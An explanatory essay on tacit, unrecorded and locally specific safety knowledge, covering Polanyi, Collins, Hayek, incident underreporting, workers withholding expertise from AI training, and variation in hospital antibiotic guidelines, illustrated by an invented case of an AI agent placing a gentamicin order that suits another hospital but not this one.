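# Tacit, unwritten and local safety knowledge, and what AI models trained on text can know of it

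## What is tacit, unwritten or local safety knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but cannot, or do not, put fully into words. Much of the knowledge that keeps hospitals, chemical plants and building sites safe is tacit, or is unknown to outsiders for a simpler reason. Experienced staff may pass it on only by word of mouth, it may be stored on an internal server, or it may be a legal limit that applies only in one jurisdiction. Philosophers, sociologists and economists have written about such knowledge since at least the 1940s. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence because language models learn mainly from written text, and people now let them take actions as well as answer questions.

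In this invented case, it is late evening and a hospital doctor tells an AI agent to start an antibiotic for the patient in bed 12, who has a kidney infection that seems to have reached the blood. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, and this one can read the patient's chart and place orders in the hospital's prescribing system. It orders gentamicin, a long-established antibiotic, at 7 milligrams per kilogram of body weight once a day.

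That would be a good order in the hospital half an hour away across the border, but here it goes wrong in several ways. Bacteria on these wards often survive gentamicin, so the hospital's formulary (the list of drugs it stocks and allows, often with its own doses and restrictions) makes a related drug, amikacin, the first choice. When doctors here do use gentamicin, the hospital's protocol sets the dose at 5 milligrams, because the laboratory designed its blood-level checks for that dose. This country's health ministry, unlike its neighbour's, requires a kidney test before the first dose, and publishes the rule on its website. The prescribing system also schedules every "once daily" drug for six in the morning, so a patient who gets a first dose at eleven at night will get a second seven hours later unless someone changes the time. Too much gentamicin can damage the kidneys and hearing. The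 ward pharmacist warns every new doctor about the six o'clock dose, but no document mentions it.

Nothing in the order is bad medicine in general, and a competent pharmacist who didn't know which hospital it came from might well approve it.

### Polanyi: knowing more than we can tell

Most discussions start from Michael Polanyi's phrase "we can know more than we can tell", in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). Polanyi was a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. One of his favourite examples was the human face. People can pick out a face they know from a million others but cannot say how they do it.

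An earlier paper, Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains more fully why such knowledge is hard to put into words. A person can be aware of something by attending to it, or by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts, which she notices only insofar as the ride goes well. If she turns her attention to those acts, she rides worse, and Polanyi thought that complete attention to them would stop her riding altogether. The acts are hard to describe because she would have to attend to them, and the skill works only while she attends to the ride instead.

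Polanyi took several of his examples from hospitals. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he held that this knowledge is useless to students until they have learned to apply it at the bedside under a teacher. Another example is percussion, which means tapping a patient's body and judging what lies beneath by sound and feel. A night nurse who feels that a patient is getting worse before any number on the chart has changed probably has this kind of knowledge.

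He also relied on an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McLeary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects learned to anticipate the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to collect safety knowledge by interview, because people may anticipate a danger correctly and still be wrong about what warned them.

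There is an obvious reply, which is that somebody could study the skill and write it down. Polanyi granted part of this. Motion studies do identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and he even supplied a formula for balancing a bicycle: a rider who tips by an angle α should steer into a curve whose radius *r* grows with the square of the speed *v* and shrinks as the angle grows, or

*r* ∝ *v*² / α

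Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes the sociologist Harry Collins, who says that no human can ride a bicycle by following the formula for balancing, though a robot with much faster reactions might. So the formula can be written down, but a person who reads it still can't ride by it. Polanyi wrote that every instruction leaves a gap that the pupil has to cross by his own effort, and that in doing so he learns something the teacher could not tell him.

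### Collins: three reasons for not telling

"Cannot tell" could mean that someone can never put the knowledge into words, that they can't do so yet, or that they can't tell it to a particular person. Collins (2010) argued in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* that the word "tacit" was being used for three quite different things, which he distinguished by what prevents the knowledge from being told.

*Relational* tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but don't. Some people keep it secret. Others know things that would take too much work to write out, like the old warehouseman who can walk to any part in the store but could never list the stock. Often an expert doesn't realise that the newcomer lacks some small essential fact, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences". Sometimes the expert does the right thing out of habit, without knowing that it matters.

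Collins had seen all this among laser builders in the 1970s when, as Thornton recounts, he visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build a new type of gas laser that American laboratories already had running. No scientist succeeded with written sources alone; everyone who succeeded had also got something crucial from personal contact. One builder, Bob Harrison, knew that certain electrical leads had to be "short", but when he made them what he considered short, the laser would not work. To get them short enough, he had to hang large, heavy capacitors upside down in a steel frame. Once the electronics were better understood, the rule could be written down as eight inches or less. Collins concluded that any one piece of relational knowledge can be put into words, but that all of it can never be put into words at once, because there will always be more secrets, more wrong guesses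 about what other people know, and more causes that nobody has noticed. The pharmacist's warning about the six o'clock dose is a simple example of relational knowledge.

*Somatic* tacit knowledge is held in the body and brain. Examples are balancing on a bicycle and sliding a needle into a difficult vein. Science may one day describe such a skill completely, but people would still have to practise it.

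*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a community. Collins's example is again the bicycle, this time in traffic. On a visit to China in 2005 he saw people cycle at night without lights, which Western riders would think suicidal. His own driver, to save a few hundred metres, left an elevated highway by the on-ramp, against the flow, and the oncoming vehicles passed on either side. The Chinese passengers found this unremarkable. These are a traveller's anecdotes without accident figures (and Collins allows that things may have changed since), so they don't establish that the roads were safe. They do make it plausible that the same manoeuvre carries a very different risk depending on whether oncoming drivers expect it. Collins also denied that his descriptions amounted to rules for driving in China. He summed up both Italian and Chinese driving as "collective responsibility", yet Chinese habits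 would not work in Italy. Hospital staff similarly share a sense of when a junior doctor may depart from the protocol and when to wake the consultant.

Collins grades the three kinds as weak, medium and strong, by how hard they are to put into words. In a later reply to reviewers, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, he wrote that relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", and that nobody can make collective knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though this leaves open that some future genius might. He added that the three mostly occur together and feel the same to the person learning them. A new doctor who follows the ward pharmacist around for a month picks up all three and could not tell them apart.

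The early laser builders copied working designs, including their short leads, without knowing that the length mattered. Thornton questions in what sense anybody knew it, and thinks Collins has drifted from what people know to how a process works. He seems to be right about this example. But the example is troubling for safety whether it describes knowledge or only a process. A crew may have picked up a habit by copying others, without knowing that it protects them. Nobody will write that habit down or mention it in an interview, and the crew will most likely discover that it mattered only after they stop doing it.

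### Hayek: the circumstances of time and place

Local knowledge can be easy to express. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, an argument against central economic planning, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) drew attention to "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a machine that stands idle part of the day, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, and a ship about to sail half empty. Anyone who knows one of these facts can state it in a sentence, but such facts are scattered among thousands of people and soon go out of date. Hayek also reminded readers how much anyone has to learn in a job after finishing the theoretical training.

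He thought that such knowledge could not reach a central authority as statistics, because statisticians must group together things that differ in location and quality, and a decision may depend on exactly those differences. The point applies fairly directly to bed 12. A national figure for gentamicin resistance averages wards where the drug works with wards where it fails, but the doctor needs to know whether it works on this ward. She also needs to know whether the pharmacy ran out of amikacin this afternoon.

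Hayek concluded that decisions should rest with the "man on the spot". That person knows too little about the wider world, but Hayek argued that the price system makes up for this. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without having to learn why. Hazards have no signal quite like this to warn an outsider that an ordinary order has become dangerous in a particular building, so someone has to tell the outsider, or the outsider has to think to ask.

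### What reaches a model, and how

A text-trained model is a language model whose knowledge comes mainly from written material. During training, the model goes through an enormous amount of text, predicting each next piece, and software adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the correct piece slightly more probable. Developers then train it further by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. The finished model contains the adjusted numbers but not the texts. It retains a fact repeated on thousands of pages well, but may retain almost nothing of a dose that appeared once, on one hospital's website.

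A model can also get knowledge at the time of use. If someone gives it a document along with a question, it can use the document in its answer without any change to its internal numbers. Retrieval automates this step with software that searches a collection, such as the hospital's internal protocols, and gives the model relevant passages along with the question. An agent with a search tool can also run searches itself. In both cases, the document has to exist and the software needs permission to open it.

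For a model trained on text, the most important thing about a piece of safety knowledge is how close it came to being published. Safety knowledge can be divided into four kinds on this basis.

| Sort of knowledge | In the case of bed 12 | Could a model have met it in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that resists words | The night nurse's sense that the patient is getting worse | No, only people's attempts to describe it |
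| Knowledge that could be stated but that nobody recorded | The pharmacist's warning about the six o'clock dose | No, though perhaps a similar warning from another hospital |
| Private text | The formulary and the 5-milligram protocol | Not normally |
| Public text that is valid in one place only | The ministry's rule about the kidney test | Yes |

Collins's somatic and collective knowledge fall in the top row, and most of his relational knowledge falls in the second. The other two rows contain no tacit knowledge. The formulary, for example, is fully explicit, but outsiders can't read it.

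The same kinds of knowledge exist outside hospitals. A plant operator can tell from a pump's sound that it is about to fail. Manuals contain sentences like "listen for a change in pitch", but it is disputed how much a model can learn from them. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models miss the spoken exchanges in which experts form their judgement. A crane crew knows that the ground by the east gate gives way after rain. Any of them could write that down, but until someone does, no search will find it. A chemical company files an internal report on a valve that read "closed" while it was open. That knowledge is already written down but access is restricted, so retrieval with permission is the natural remedy. If the company published the report, the knowledge would move to a different row of the table.

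Some published safety knowledge applies only in certain places or institutions. It poses a different problem, because a model may already have been trained on everything it needs. For example, a black wire is normally live in American house wiring but neutral in British houses wired to the old colour code. Both facts have been in print for decades, and any large model's training data will contain them many times. The model still has to attach each rule to the right country or institution, and then identify which country the house is in.

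The agent's order for bed 12 contains errors from more than one row of the table, so no single fix will correct it. Giving the agent the hospital's formulary and protocols will correct the drug and the dose. The agent will request the kidney test if its model has learned the ministry's rule and can identify which side of the border it is working on. Even with both fixes, the second dose will be given at six in the morning unless the pharmacist happens to be on shift.

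## Why does so much knowledge of hazards never reach public text?

Suppose the patient in bed 12 does get the second dose of gentamicin seven hours after the first. Before a stranger could read about it, somebody on the ward would have to recognise it as an incident and file a report, and the hospital would have to release the report. Somebody would then have to keep passing on the lesson after everyone involved had changed jobs. Knowledge of hazards is lost at each of these steps, and much of it is never written down at all, because the people who write procedures often don't know how the work gets done.

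### Work as imagined and work as done

Safety researchers use "work as imagined" for the job as managers, designers and procedure writers picture it, and "work as done" for what people actually do. Erik Hollnagel did much to spread the terms, notably in *Safety-I and Safety-II* (2014), though French ergonomists had distinguished the prescribed task from the real activity since the 1950s. A procedure writer has to assume a certain number of staff and working equipment. A nurse at three in the morning may have a colleague off sick and a scanner with a flat battery, so she adjusts. Hollnagel argued that such adjustments are why work mostly goes well and occasionally goes badly.

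*Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel et al., 2008) describes how nurses in American hospitals departed from the written procedure for giving barcoded medicines. Under that procedure, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug, and the computer checks that they match. Koppel and colleagues counted 15 kinds of workaround and 31 causes, including smudged labels, dead batteries, and wristbands that patients had chewed or soaked. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' barcodes, on a doorframe for example, and scanned those instead of the wristbands. Nurses overrode the system's alerts for about 10% of the medications they charted.

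Ward staff know that a scan in the log does not prove the nurse stood beside the right patient, though anyone who knew only the written policy would assume it did. The workaround breaks policy, so staff have a reason not to write it down. Steven Shorrock, a British ergonomist, uses the term "work as disclosed" for what people are prepared to tell others about how they work, which may be all an interviewer hears.

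Writers also leave things out when nobody is breaking a rule, as they did with the TEA laser, a gas laser that Collins (1974) studied in *The TEA Set*. A Canadian defence laboratory first got one working early in 1968, and the work stayed classified for two years. The first journal article appeared in June 1970. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build one from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports. He allowed that someone still might, since it is always possible to reinvent the laser from scratch.

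Some of the omissions were deliberate. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove you have done it, "but never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others came from the format. Collins explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that builders made their leads too long because a circuit diagram doesn't show how far apart the parts sit.

There were also things the builders themselves didn't know. One had four theories of how the laser worked that contradicted each other. The laboratory behind one electrode design passed on equations for its shape, along with the impression that the machining had to be very exact. A British laboratory found the machining impossible. But another British laboratory had filed the shape roughly from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated the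 avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. By the time he published, one unusually complete article gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. The American laboratory that set out to follow it first telephoned the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right, and changed the electrode material after the call.

Such delays can last much longer. Russian physicists measured how little energy a vibrating piece of sapphire loses, but Western laboratories did not manage to repeat the measurement until 1999, some twenty years later. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blamed at least part of the delay on the failure to pass on tacit knowledge.

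Both cases come from advanced physics research, and routine work is probably better documented. But a laser builder knows something is missing when the laser doesn't fire, whereas someone who follows a written procedure that lacks a precaution may get the intended result fifty times and conclude that the procedure is complete.

### Few incidents become reports

Hospitals run reporting systems partly to catch what their procedures miss. To measure how much a system catches, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on staff reporting, and they usually get it by reviewing patients' records.

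The Office of Inspector General at the US health department compared the harm done by care to a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 with what hospital reporting systems had recorded, and published the results in 2012. The systems had captured about 14% of the events in which care had harmed a patient. Hospital administrators said that staff would not have considered about 62% of all the events something to report, and that another 25% were of a kind staff normally reported but hadn't this time.

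Sari and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of Routine System for Reporting Patient Safety Incidents in an NHS Hospital*, reviewed 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. The patients' notes and the hospital's reporting system together revealed 324 incidents, and the reporting system contained 54 of them. The reviewers had not found 21 of those 54 in the notes, so record review also misses some incidents. Classen and colleagues (2011) found a much lower share reported at three American hospitals, where voluntary reports captured four of the 393 adverse events found by any method.

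In all three comparisons, staff had reported fewer than one event in five, but the definitions of an incident differ too much for the results to be usefully averaged. Near misses are harder to count, because an error that someone catches in time may leave no trace in the notes that reviewers read.

The early gentamicin dose would probably fall among the 62%. The chart would show a once-daily drug that a nurse gave at the scheduled time. If the patient developed kidney damage a few days later, the doctors would have plenty of other explanations, including the infection.

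### Reports that outsiders cannot read

Even when someone files a report, the law may help keep it private. Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of an incident to a registered patient safety organisation, and a patient who sues generally cannot obtain that analysis. The reasoning is that staff will not write frankly about a mistake if a lawyer may later read their words aloud in court.

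Legal settlements can also keep knowledge of hazards from the public. Sage and colleagues (2015) examined 124 malpractice claims settled by the University of Texas System and found non-disclosure clauses in 110 of the agreements. Nearly all such settlements keep the sum secret, which matters little for safety, but 51 of the 110 also barred the patient from disclosing the facts of the claim, and 29 barred reports to regulators.

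Trade secrecy has a similar effect in industry. American manufacturers may leave a chemical's exact identity off its safety data sheet as a trade secret, but they must still describe the hazards and must reveal the identity to a treating doctor in an emergency. In January 2014, a Freedom Industries tank leaked into the Elk River in West Virginia and contaminated the tap water of about 300,000 people. The company took twelve days to tell officials that the tank had held a second product, and at first it withheld that product's exact make-up as proprietary.

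A lot of private text stays private only because nobody had a reason to publish it. For example, some NHS hospitals let anyone read their antibiotic guidelines, while others keep them behind a staff login.

When a chemist mixes two reagents and the flask erupts, she normally reports it only within her own company, so a chemist at another firm can later make the same mistake. The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit association of life-science companies, launched the Chemical Safety Library in 2017 so that laboratories could share these reports. Chemists submit short entries on the substances involved and what happened, and can read everyone else's for free. Companies can also load the entries into their electronic lab notebooks, so that a warning appears when someone plans a similar reaction. CAS, the chemical-information division of the American Chemical Society, later took over the hosting.

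Reaction hazards suit a library like this unusually well because the same two chemicals behave in much the same way wherever they are mixed, although scale and cooling make a difference. An entry about the six o'clock dose would be useless, or even misleading, in a hospital with different prescribing software. Even for chemistry, the library is only a partial remedy because, like a hospital's reporting system, it depends on people choosing to submit entries.

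Even published warnings may go unheeded. In 1982, letters from industrial chemists to *Chemical & Engineering News* described runaway reactions of sodium hydride in a common solvent, dimethylformamide. Other chemists went on using the combination, and in 2019 Yang and colleagues still saw a need for a full paper on its explosion hazards.

### Organisations forget

Trevor Kletz, for many years a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, collected accounts of accidents that repeated earlier ones, often in the same company. His books include *Lessons from Disaster: How Organizations Have No Memory and Accidents Recur* (1993). In the pattern he described, a company adds a precaution after an accident. Ten years later, most of the people who remember the accident have moved on. A new manager who wants to save time or money drops the precaution because it is tedious and nobody can explain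 it. The decision looks sound because nothing goes wrong for a while.

Most of his remedies involved recording the reason for a rule alongside the rule. He wanted every instruction to include a note explaining why it existed and describing the accident that had prompted it, and he urged managers never to abandon a procedure until they knew why someone had adopted it. He also recommended keeping a "black book" in every control room, a folder of old accident reports that newcomers had to read and others could browse on a quiet shift. The folder would preserve incident lore, the stories workers tell each other about accidents and near misses, before the workers who know them retire.

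Public reports don't prevent forgetting either. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, a presidential commission published a long account of how NASA had come to accept a known fault as normal. Seventeen years later *Columbia* was lost, and investigators concluded that NASA had returned to much the same habits. Anyone at the agency could have read the earlier report, and although *Columbia* had a different fault, the report's findings about how managers treat bad news still applied.

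Fogbank is the code name for a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it around the end of the 1980s and later needed more to refurbish the weapons. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Restarting production took about a year longer than planned and cost nearly $70 million extra.

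According to an account from Los Alamos National Laboratory the same year, the original workers had not known everything that made their process succeed, so even a complete set of their notes would have left it out. Collins would have recognised the problem. Fogbank concerns production, but there is little reason to think that knowledge of hazards lasts any better. If anything, it should last less well, because a factory notices at once when it can no longer make its product but may not notice when it has forgotten a hazard.

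### People hold back what they know

None of the laser builders told Collins that a rival had flatly refused them a visit, and nearly all said their own laboratory was open to anybody. Under closer questioning, some admitted that they answered every question but volunteered nothing. One said he had always told "nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". This tactic works because a visitor doesn't know which questions matter. They used it because they were competing, and small laboratories in particular feared that larger ones would pick up their ideas and get ahead.

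Employees have similar reasons to be careful with employers. Sarah O'Connor, in The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), recalls the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor. In the early twentieth century, he sent managers onto factory floors with stopwatches and notebooks to record what workers had until then passed on by word of mouth. Taylor complained that workers deliberately kept their employers ignorant of how fast a job could be done. They had some reason to, since employers often cut the rate per piece when work got faster.

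AI gives people a new reason to withhold what they know. Michelle (2026), in *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement*, reported in September that workers were withholding expertise even from colleagues, for fear that companies would use it to train AI. A year earlier, the consultancy Adaptavist surveyed 4,000 knowledge workers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Canada. It found that 35% were gatekeeping knowledge to protect their jobs and 38% were reluctant to train others in their areas of strength, according to Workplace Journal's *AI job fears driving knowledge hoarding in workplaces, report finds* (2025). In the same survey, 60% worried about losing critical knowledge when colleagues left, as HR Reporter's *Employees reacting to AI with ‘knowledge hiding,’ job insecurity* noted. The survey doesn't show how many of those guarding their knowledge would have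 done so without AI, as Taylor's workers did.

In an experiment reported in *Labor as Capital*, Cullen, Li and Li (2025) recruited 1,039 full-time American workers online and showed each one of two short videos about AI at work. Both videos covered the same AI abilities, but only one explained that developers can train such systems on recordings of employees doing their jobs. Workers who saw that version were less willing to document their work, give a recorded demonstration or accept more monitoring. Withholding rose by 35% on an index that combined these answers with questions about private messages and AI chat histories.

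Those answers only state intentions, so Cullen and colleagues also tested what people would do. Everyone in the sample earned money on the side by filling in surveys, and the researchers asked for permission to use that day's answers to develop an AI that would do the same work. Most people said yes, and the video made a difference of only about 3%, which was barely significant. A March 2026 version of the paper, with 971 participants, found a much larger effect. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, 41% of those who saw the training explanation turned down a $10 bonus for their past survey data, against 25% of the others. That video mentioned the participants' own survey responses, which may be why it had more effect. The size of the effect is unsettled, but some people do give up money to keep their data out of training.

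They also have plenty to withhold. In the 2025 sample, more than 80% said they had expertise in areas such as client interaction and project management that their employer had not recorded. Most were office workers, though, and only 6% worked in healthcare. The researchers didn't ask about hazards, and people may be more willing to share a warning that could prevent an injury than a way to keep a client happy. But knowledge that keeps a worker safe often also makes her valuable to her employer. An operator who can hear that a pump is about to fail is safer and harder to replace, and if she teaches her colleagues to hear it, she becomes easier to replace.

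Cullen and colleagues also worked out why holding back can be rational, in a model with two periods. In the first, workers reveal some amount of knowledge, *k*₁, and the firm uses it to train an AI. In the second, the firm can get output α(*k*₁) from a position even if it leaves the position empty. Workers and the firm then bargain over wages. In a simplified case, a worker who would produce *k* gets a share β of what the firm would lose without her:

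wage = β × (*k* − α(*k*₁))

Without AI, α is zero and the worker loses nothing by being open, but with AI, everything she reveals now lowers her wage later. Most workers in the survey wanted the right to sell their own data individually. In the model, this right restores openness but may leave workers poorer, because if ten operators know much the same thing, each one's sale weakens the bargaining position of the other nine. Collective ownership, where the workers sell together or not at all, avoids this problem.

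*Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) also relies on theory alone but reaches a different answer. In its model, a worker can do her job well and still obstruct the training of her replacement, for example by leaving out context when she diagnoses a problem or by dealing with customers through unrecorded channels. The training can't be completed without her cooperation, and she loses her job once it is. The threat of dismissal is therefore weaker, and the firm has to pay her more. If the firm could credibly promise a bonus on completion, she would have no reason to delay. The paper opens with a real dispute at Meta, which in April 2026 began recording employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screens as training data while it was cutting about a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the programme, and by June the company had scaled it back.

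### What more disclosure could cure

Closed reports are the easiest case, because they are already written and only have to be released. A rule that made everything public would probably backfire, since people write these reports partly because they are promised confidentiality. Aviation has a workable compromise in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send in accounts of what went wrong, NASA staff remove the names, and many of the accounts go into a database that anyone can search. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Hospitals could publish far more on those terms than they do, and companies could describe what a leaking valve did without revealing trade secrets.

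Disclosure could also help keep safety knowledge from being forgotten, as long as the reason for each rule is published with it. A published accident report remains available after everyone it mentions has retired. But as the *Columbia* accident showed, someone still has to recognize how an old report applies to a new fault.

Releasing files does less to reveal unreported incidents. Staff who see that reports lead to changes may file more of them, but the largest group in the American figures consisted of events that nobody thought worth reporting. Someone has to look for those by reading charts or observing the ward. Gaps between procedures and practice also have to be looked for. Nurses might admit to the barcode on the doorframe if they could do so without punishment, but people can't report habits they don't notice.

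If employers simply demand more disclosure, workers may withhold more, because they fear disclosure. Better terms, through collective bargaining or a bonus, might persuade them to share what they know. But no terms could have led the Fogbank workers to disclose a fact about their process that they had never known.

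## How often is the same action safe in one place and dangerous in another?

Nobody knows the overall rate, and it isn't clear that anybody could measure it. A researcher would need a list of actions to sample from, and the answer would depend on how finely the list described them. "Give gentamicin" may be safe or dangerous almost anywhere, but "give 455 milligrams of gentamicin to this patient on this ward tonight" can happen in only one place, so there is nowhere to compare it with. Existing measurements come from narrow fields where somebody had a practical reason to compare documents, and most count differences between rules, not injuries.

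They also measure different things. Sometimes the rule differs between places but the danger is the same, as when two countries set different limits for the same dust. Sometimes the hazard itself differs, because different bacteria live on the ward or different mushrooms grow in the wood. Sometimes a name or a colour has a different meaning, so a person who reads it in the usual way picks up the wrong drug or touches the wrong wire.

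### One patient, 22 treatments

Some of the best figures on local rules come from British hospitals. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and doctors have to start antibiotics before they know which bacterium is responsible or even where the infection began. The UK has no national guidance on which antibiotics to give an adult with sepsis of unknown origin, so each NHS trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) decides for itself. *National variation in antimicrobial management of 'sepsis of unknown origin'* (Soper, Youngman and Jones, 2025) compared the trusts' guidelines on Eolas, an app hospitals use to share clinical guidelines with staff. Of 109 eligible trusts, 45 let anyone read their guidelines and 34 more gave the researchers access on request. All but one of these 79 had a guideline for sepsis of unknown origin.

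The researchers looked up the treatment for the same imaginary patient in each guideline, an adult under 65 who weighed 65 kilograms and did not have severe kidney failure. For a patient with no penicillin allergy, they found 22 different regimens (drugs or combinations of drugs). The most common was co-amoxiclav with gentamicin, in 18 of 78 guidelines. Patients with a mild or moderate penicillin allergy could get any of 31 regimens, depending on the hospital.

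Those counts are enough to put a limit on how often two hospitals agree. Let *pᵢ* be the share of guidelines that recommend regimen *i*. If someone draws two guidelines at random, and the same one may come up twice, both recommend regimen *i* with probability *pᵢ*². Adding up over all the regimens gives

P(agree) = Σ *pᵢ*²

No share is larger than 18/78, so each *pᵢ*² is at most 18/78 times *pᵢ*. The shares add up to 1, and therefore

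Σ *pᵢ*² ≤ 18/78 ≈ 23%

At least 77% of pairs of guidelines differ. The true figure must be higher, because each of the 22 regimens had at least one guideline. Agreement would be greatest if three regimens had 18 guidelines each, a fourth had six, and the other 18 had one each, in which case 83% of pairs would differ. If the guidelines outside the most common regimen were spread as evenly as possible, 92% of pairs would differ.

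Doses varied much less. Gentamicin and amikacin both belong to a family called the aminoglycosides, and 61 of the 78 guidelines included one of them. Seven preferred amikacin. Of the 54 that used gentamicin, 46 set the dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram and eight at 7. (The published abstract has "58/54" for the higher dose, but the percentage beside it, 15%, fits eight.) Two of these guidelines drawn at random give different doses about a quarter of the time:

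2 × (46/54) × (8/54) ≈ 25%

For the imaginary patient, the two doses come to 325 and 455 milligrams. More than four in five pairs of British hospitals disagree on which treatment to give, while about one in four disagree on how much gentamicin to give. The hospital in the invented case of bed 12, which put amikacin first and gave gentamicin at 5 milligrams per kilogram, would be unusual among them in its choice of drug but ordinary in its dose.

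These figures exclude 30 of the 109 trusts and all the trusts that don't use the app, and two regimens count as different even if they share one of their two drugs. The figures also date from early 2025, and such documents change quickly. Ashfield, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of general antimicrobial prescribing guidance across NHS trusts*, examined 119 British guidelines on a similar app in the autumn of 2022. Hospitals had updated about half of them within the previous two months and 97% within the previous year. Some of those updates may have been trivial, but anyone relying on a two-year-old copy probably has a version that the hospital has since replaced.

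Ashfield and colleagues also found that the guidelines classified patients differently. For pneumonia caught in hospital, 69 sorted patients by severity, 12 by how long after admission the illness began, 30 by both and eight by neither. Some counted old age towards severity, and some the need for a ventilator, so two hospitals that prescribe the same drug for "severe" pneumonia could still treat the same patient differently.

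Saddi, Preddy and colleagues (2017), in *Variation in Gentamicin Dosing and Monitoring in Pediatric Units*, sent a questionnaire to the 40 children's units in New South Wales, Australia, and 35 replied. Of those, 54% had no gentamicin protocol of their own and took their doses from elsewhere. Most units gave children with normal kidneys 7.5 milligrams per kilogram once a day, but the maximum daily dose ranged from 240 to 640 milligrams. Two thirds first checked the level of the drug in the blood before the third dose, while others checked it before the second dose or six hours into the first day.

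The researchers recorded what staff said but did not collect the protocols to check it, so the survey is weak evidence about official policy. It does show how unsettled practice was. One respondent wrote that the dose "depends on what source the prescriber uses". Another reported that the nursing manager and a senior trainee disagreed about what the unit normally did. A newcomer to such a unit who asked for the written rule would find no document and might hear different answers from different staff.

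### When a different rule means a different danger

Soper and colleagues compared recommendations, not patient outcomes, so the 83% is not a rate of danger. Most patients might do equally well on several of the 22 regimens. Hospitals may also differ for reasons that have little to do with the safety of the patient being treated. The World Health Organization (WHO) asks doctors to hold back the antibiotics in its "Watch" and "Reserve" groups so that bacteria don't become resistant to them. For patients without an allergy, 21 of the 78 guidelines recommended none of these drugs, which mainly protects future patients.

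Doctors seem to vary doses most freely where a high dose does little harm. *High variability in the dosing of commonly used antibiotics* (Metsvaht, Nellis and colleagues, 2015) covers 586 antibiotic prescriptions for newborns in 89 units across 21 European countries. Doctors often gave penicillins, which babies tolerate well, above the recommended dose. The ampicillin dose exceeded even the maximum for severe infections in 26 of 82 cases. The typical single dose of gentamicin, a riskier drug, was within the recommended range.

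Of 21 very premature babies on gentamicin, 13 got a daily amount more than 25% above or below the reference dose, mostly because of the time between doses. For vancomycin, another antibiotic with worrying side effects, 83% of doses fell below the lowest recommendation. Keeping doses low to avoid side effects can leave an infection untreated.

Other differences between hospitals do reflect a real difference in hazard. Bailey, Tully and Cooke (2015), in *Perspectives of clinical microbiologists on antimicrobial stewardship programmes within NHS trusts*, interviewed ten hospital microbiologists in England in 2011. The microbiologists said that guidelines need to take account of current resistance, but that tracking it was difficult and could delay updates. They had also found that some international guidelines conflicted and were based on resistance patterns in the countries that produced them.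 When a guideline depends on local resistance, as it did for bed 12, or on what the pharmacy has in stock, another hospital's first-choice drug may be no use.

Nobody has counted how many of the 22 regimens differ because of resistance or stock, and how many differ because of habit or the guideline writer's preference. Without that count, we don't know what share of the disagreements would endanger a patient.

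But rules that are equally safe apart can still be dangerous together, like driving on the left and driving on the right. Saddi and colleagues argue that a team gets better results from one suitable plan than from a random mixture of equally good plans. They treat this as well known and did not test it, but it could easily be true of gentamicin. About 23% of their units used the Hartford nomogram, a chart that converts a blood level into the time of the next dose. Hartford Hospital in Connecticut designed it for adults given 7 milligrams per kilogram. A patient given 5 milligrams per kilogram will have a lower blood level than she would on 7, even if her kidneys clear the drug too slowly, so the chart may put her next dose too early. The smaller dose and the chart are both sound, but they come from different systems. The order for bed 12 went wrong in much the same way, because the laboratory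 had designed its checks for a dose that the agent didn't give.

It is less clear how much harm such mixtures cause. Saddi and colleagues open with the case of a three-year-old whose doctor prescribed 75.6 milligrams of gentamicin. A nurse misread it as 756, more than the highest daily maximum that any unit reported, and three days passed before a blood test revealed the overdose. The overdose harmed the child's kidneys, but they recovered. The error was a misplaced decimal point, which could have happened even if every hospital in the state had the same protocol. Children's units in New South Wales reported 30 harmful events involving gentamicin in the first half of 2014, but no breakdown shows how many began with someone following the wrong hospital's rule.

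### One hazard, several verdicts

A workplace chemical is often equally hazardous everywhere, but authorities disagree about how much exposure to allow. Silica dust, which workers breathe when they cut stone or concrete, can cause lung cancer in any country. *Occupational exposure to respirable crystalline silica and lung cancer*, a review of the evidence on limits, found official limits in 11 countries. Five set theirs at an average of 0.05 milligrams per cubic metre of air over an eight-hour day, while the United Kingdom and Belgium allowed 0.1. An average of 0.08 in a workshop would therefore be legal in the United Kingdom but above Spain's recommended limit of 0.05. *Occupational Health Hazards* compared measured exposures with the limits of several national bodies and found that some measurements met one limit but exceeded another.

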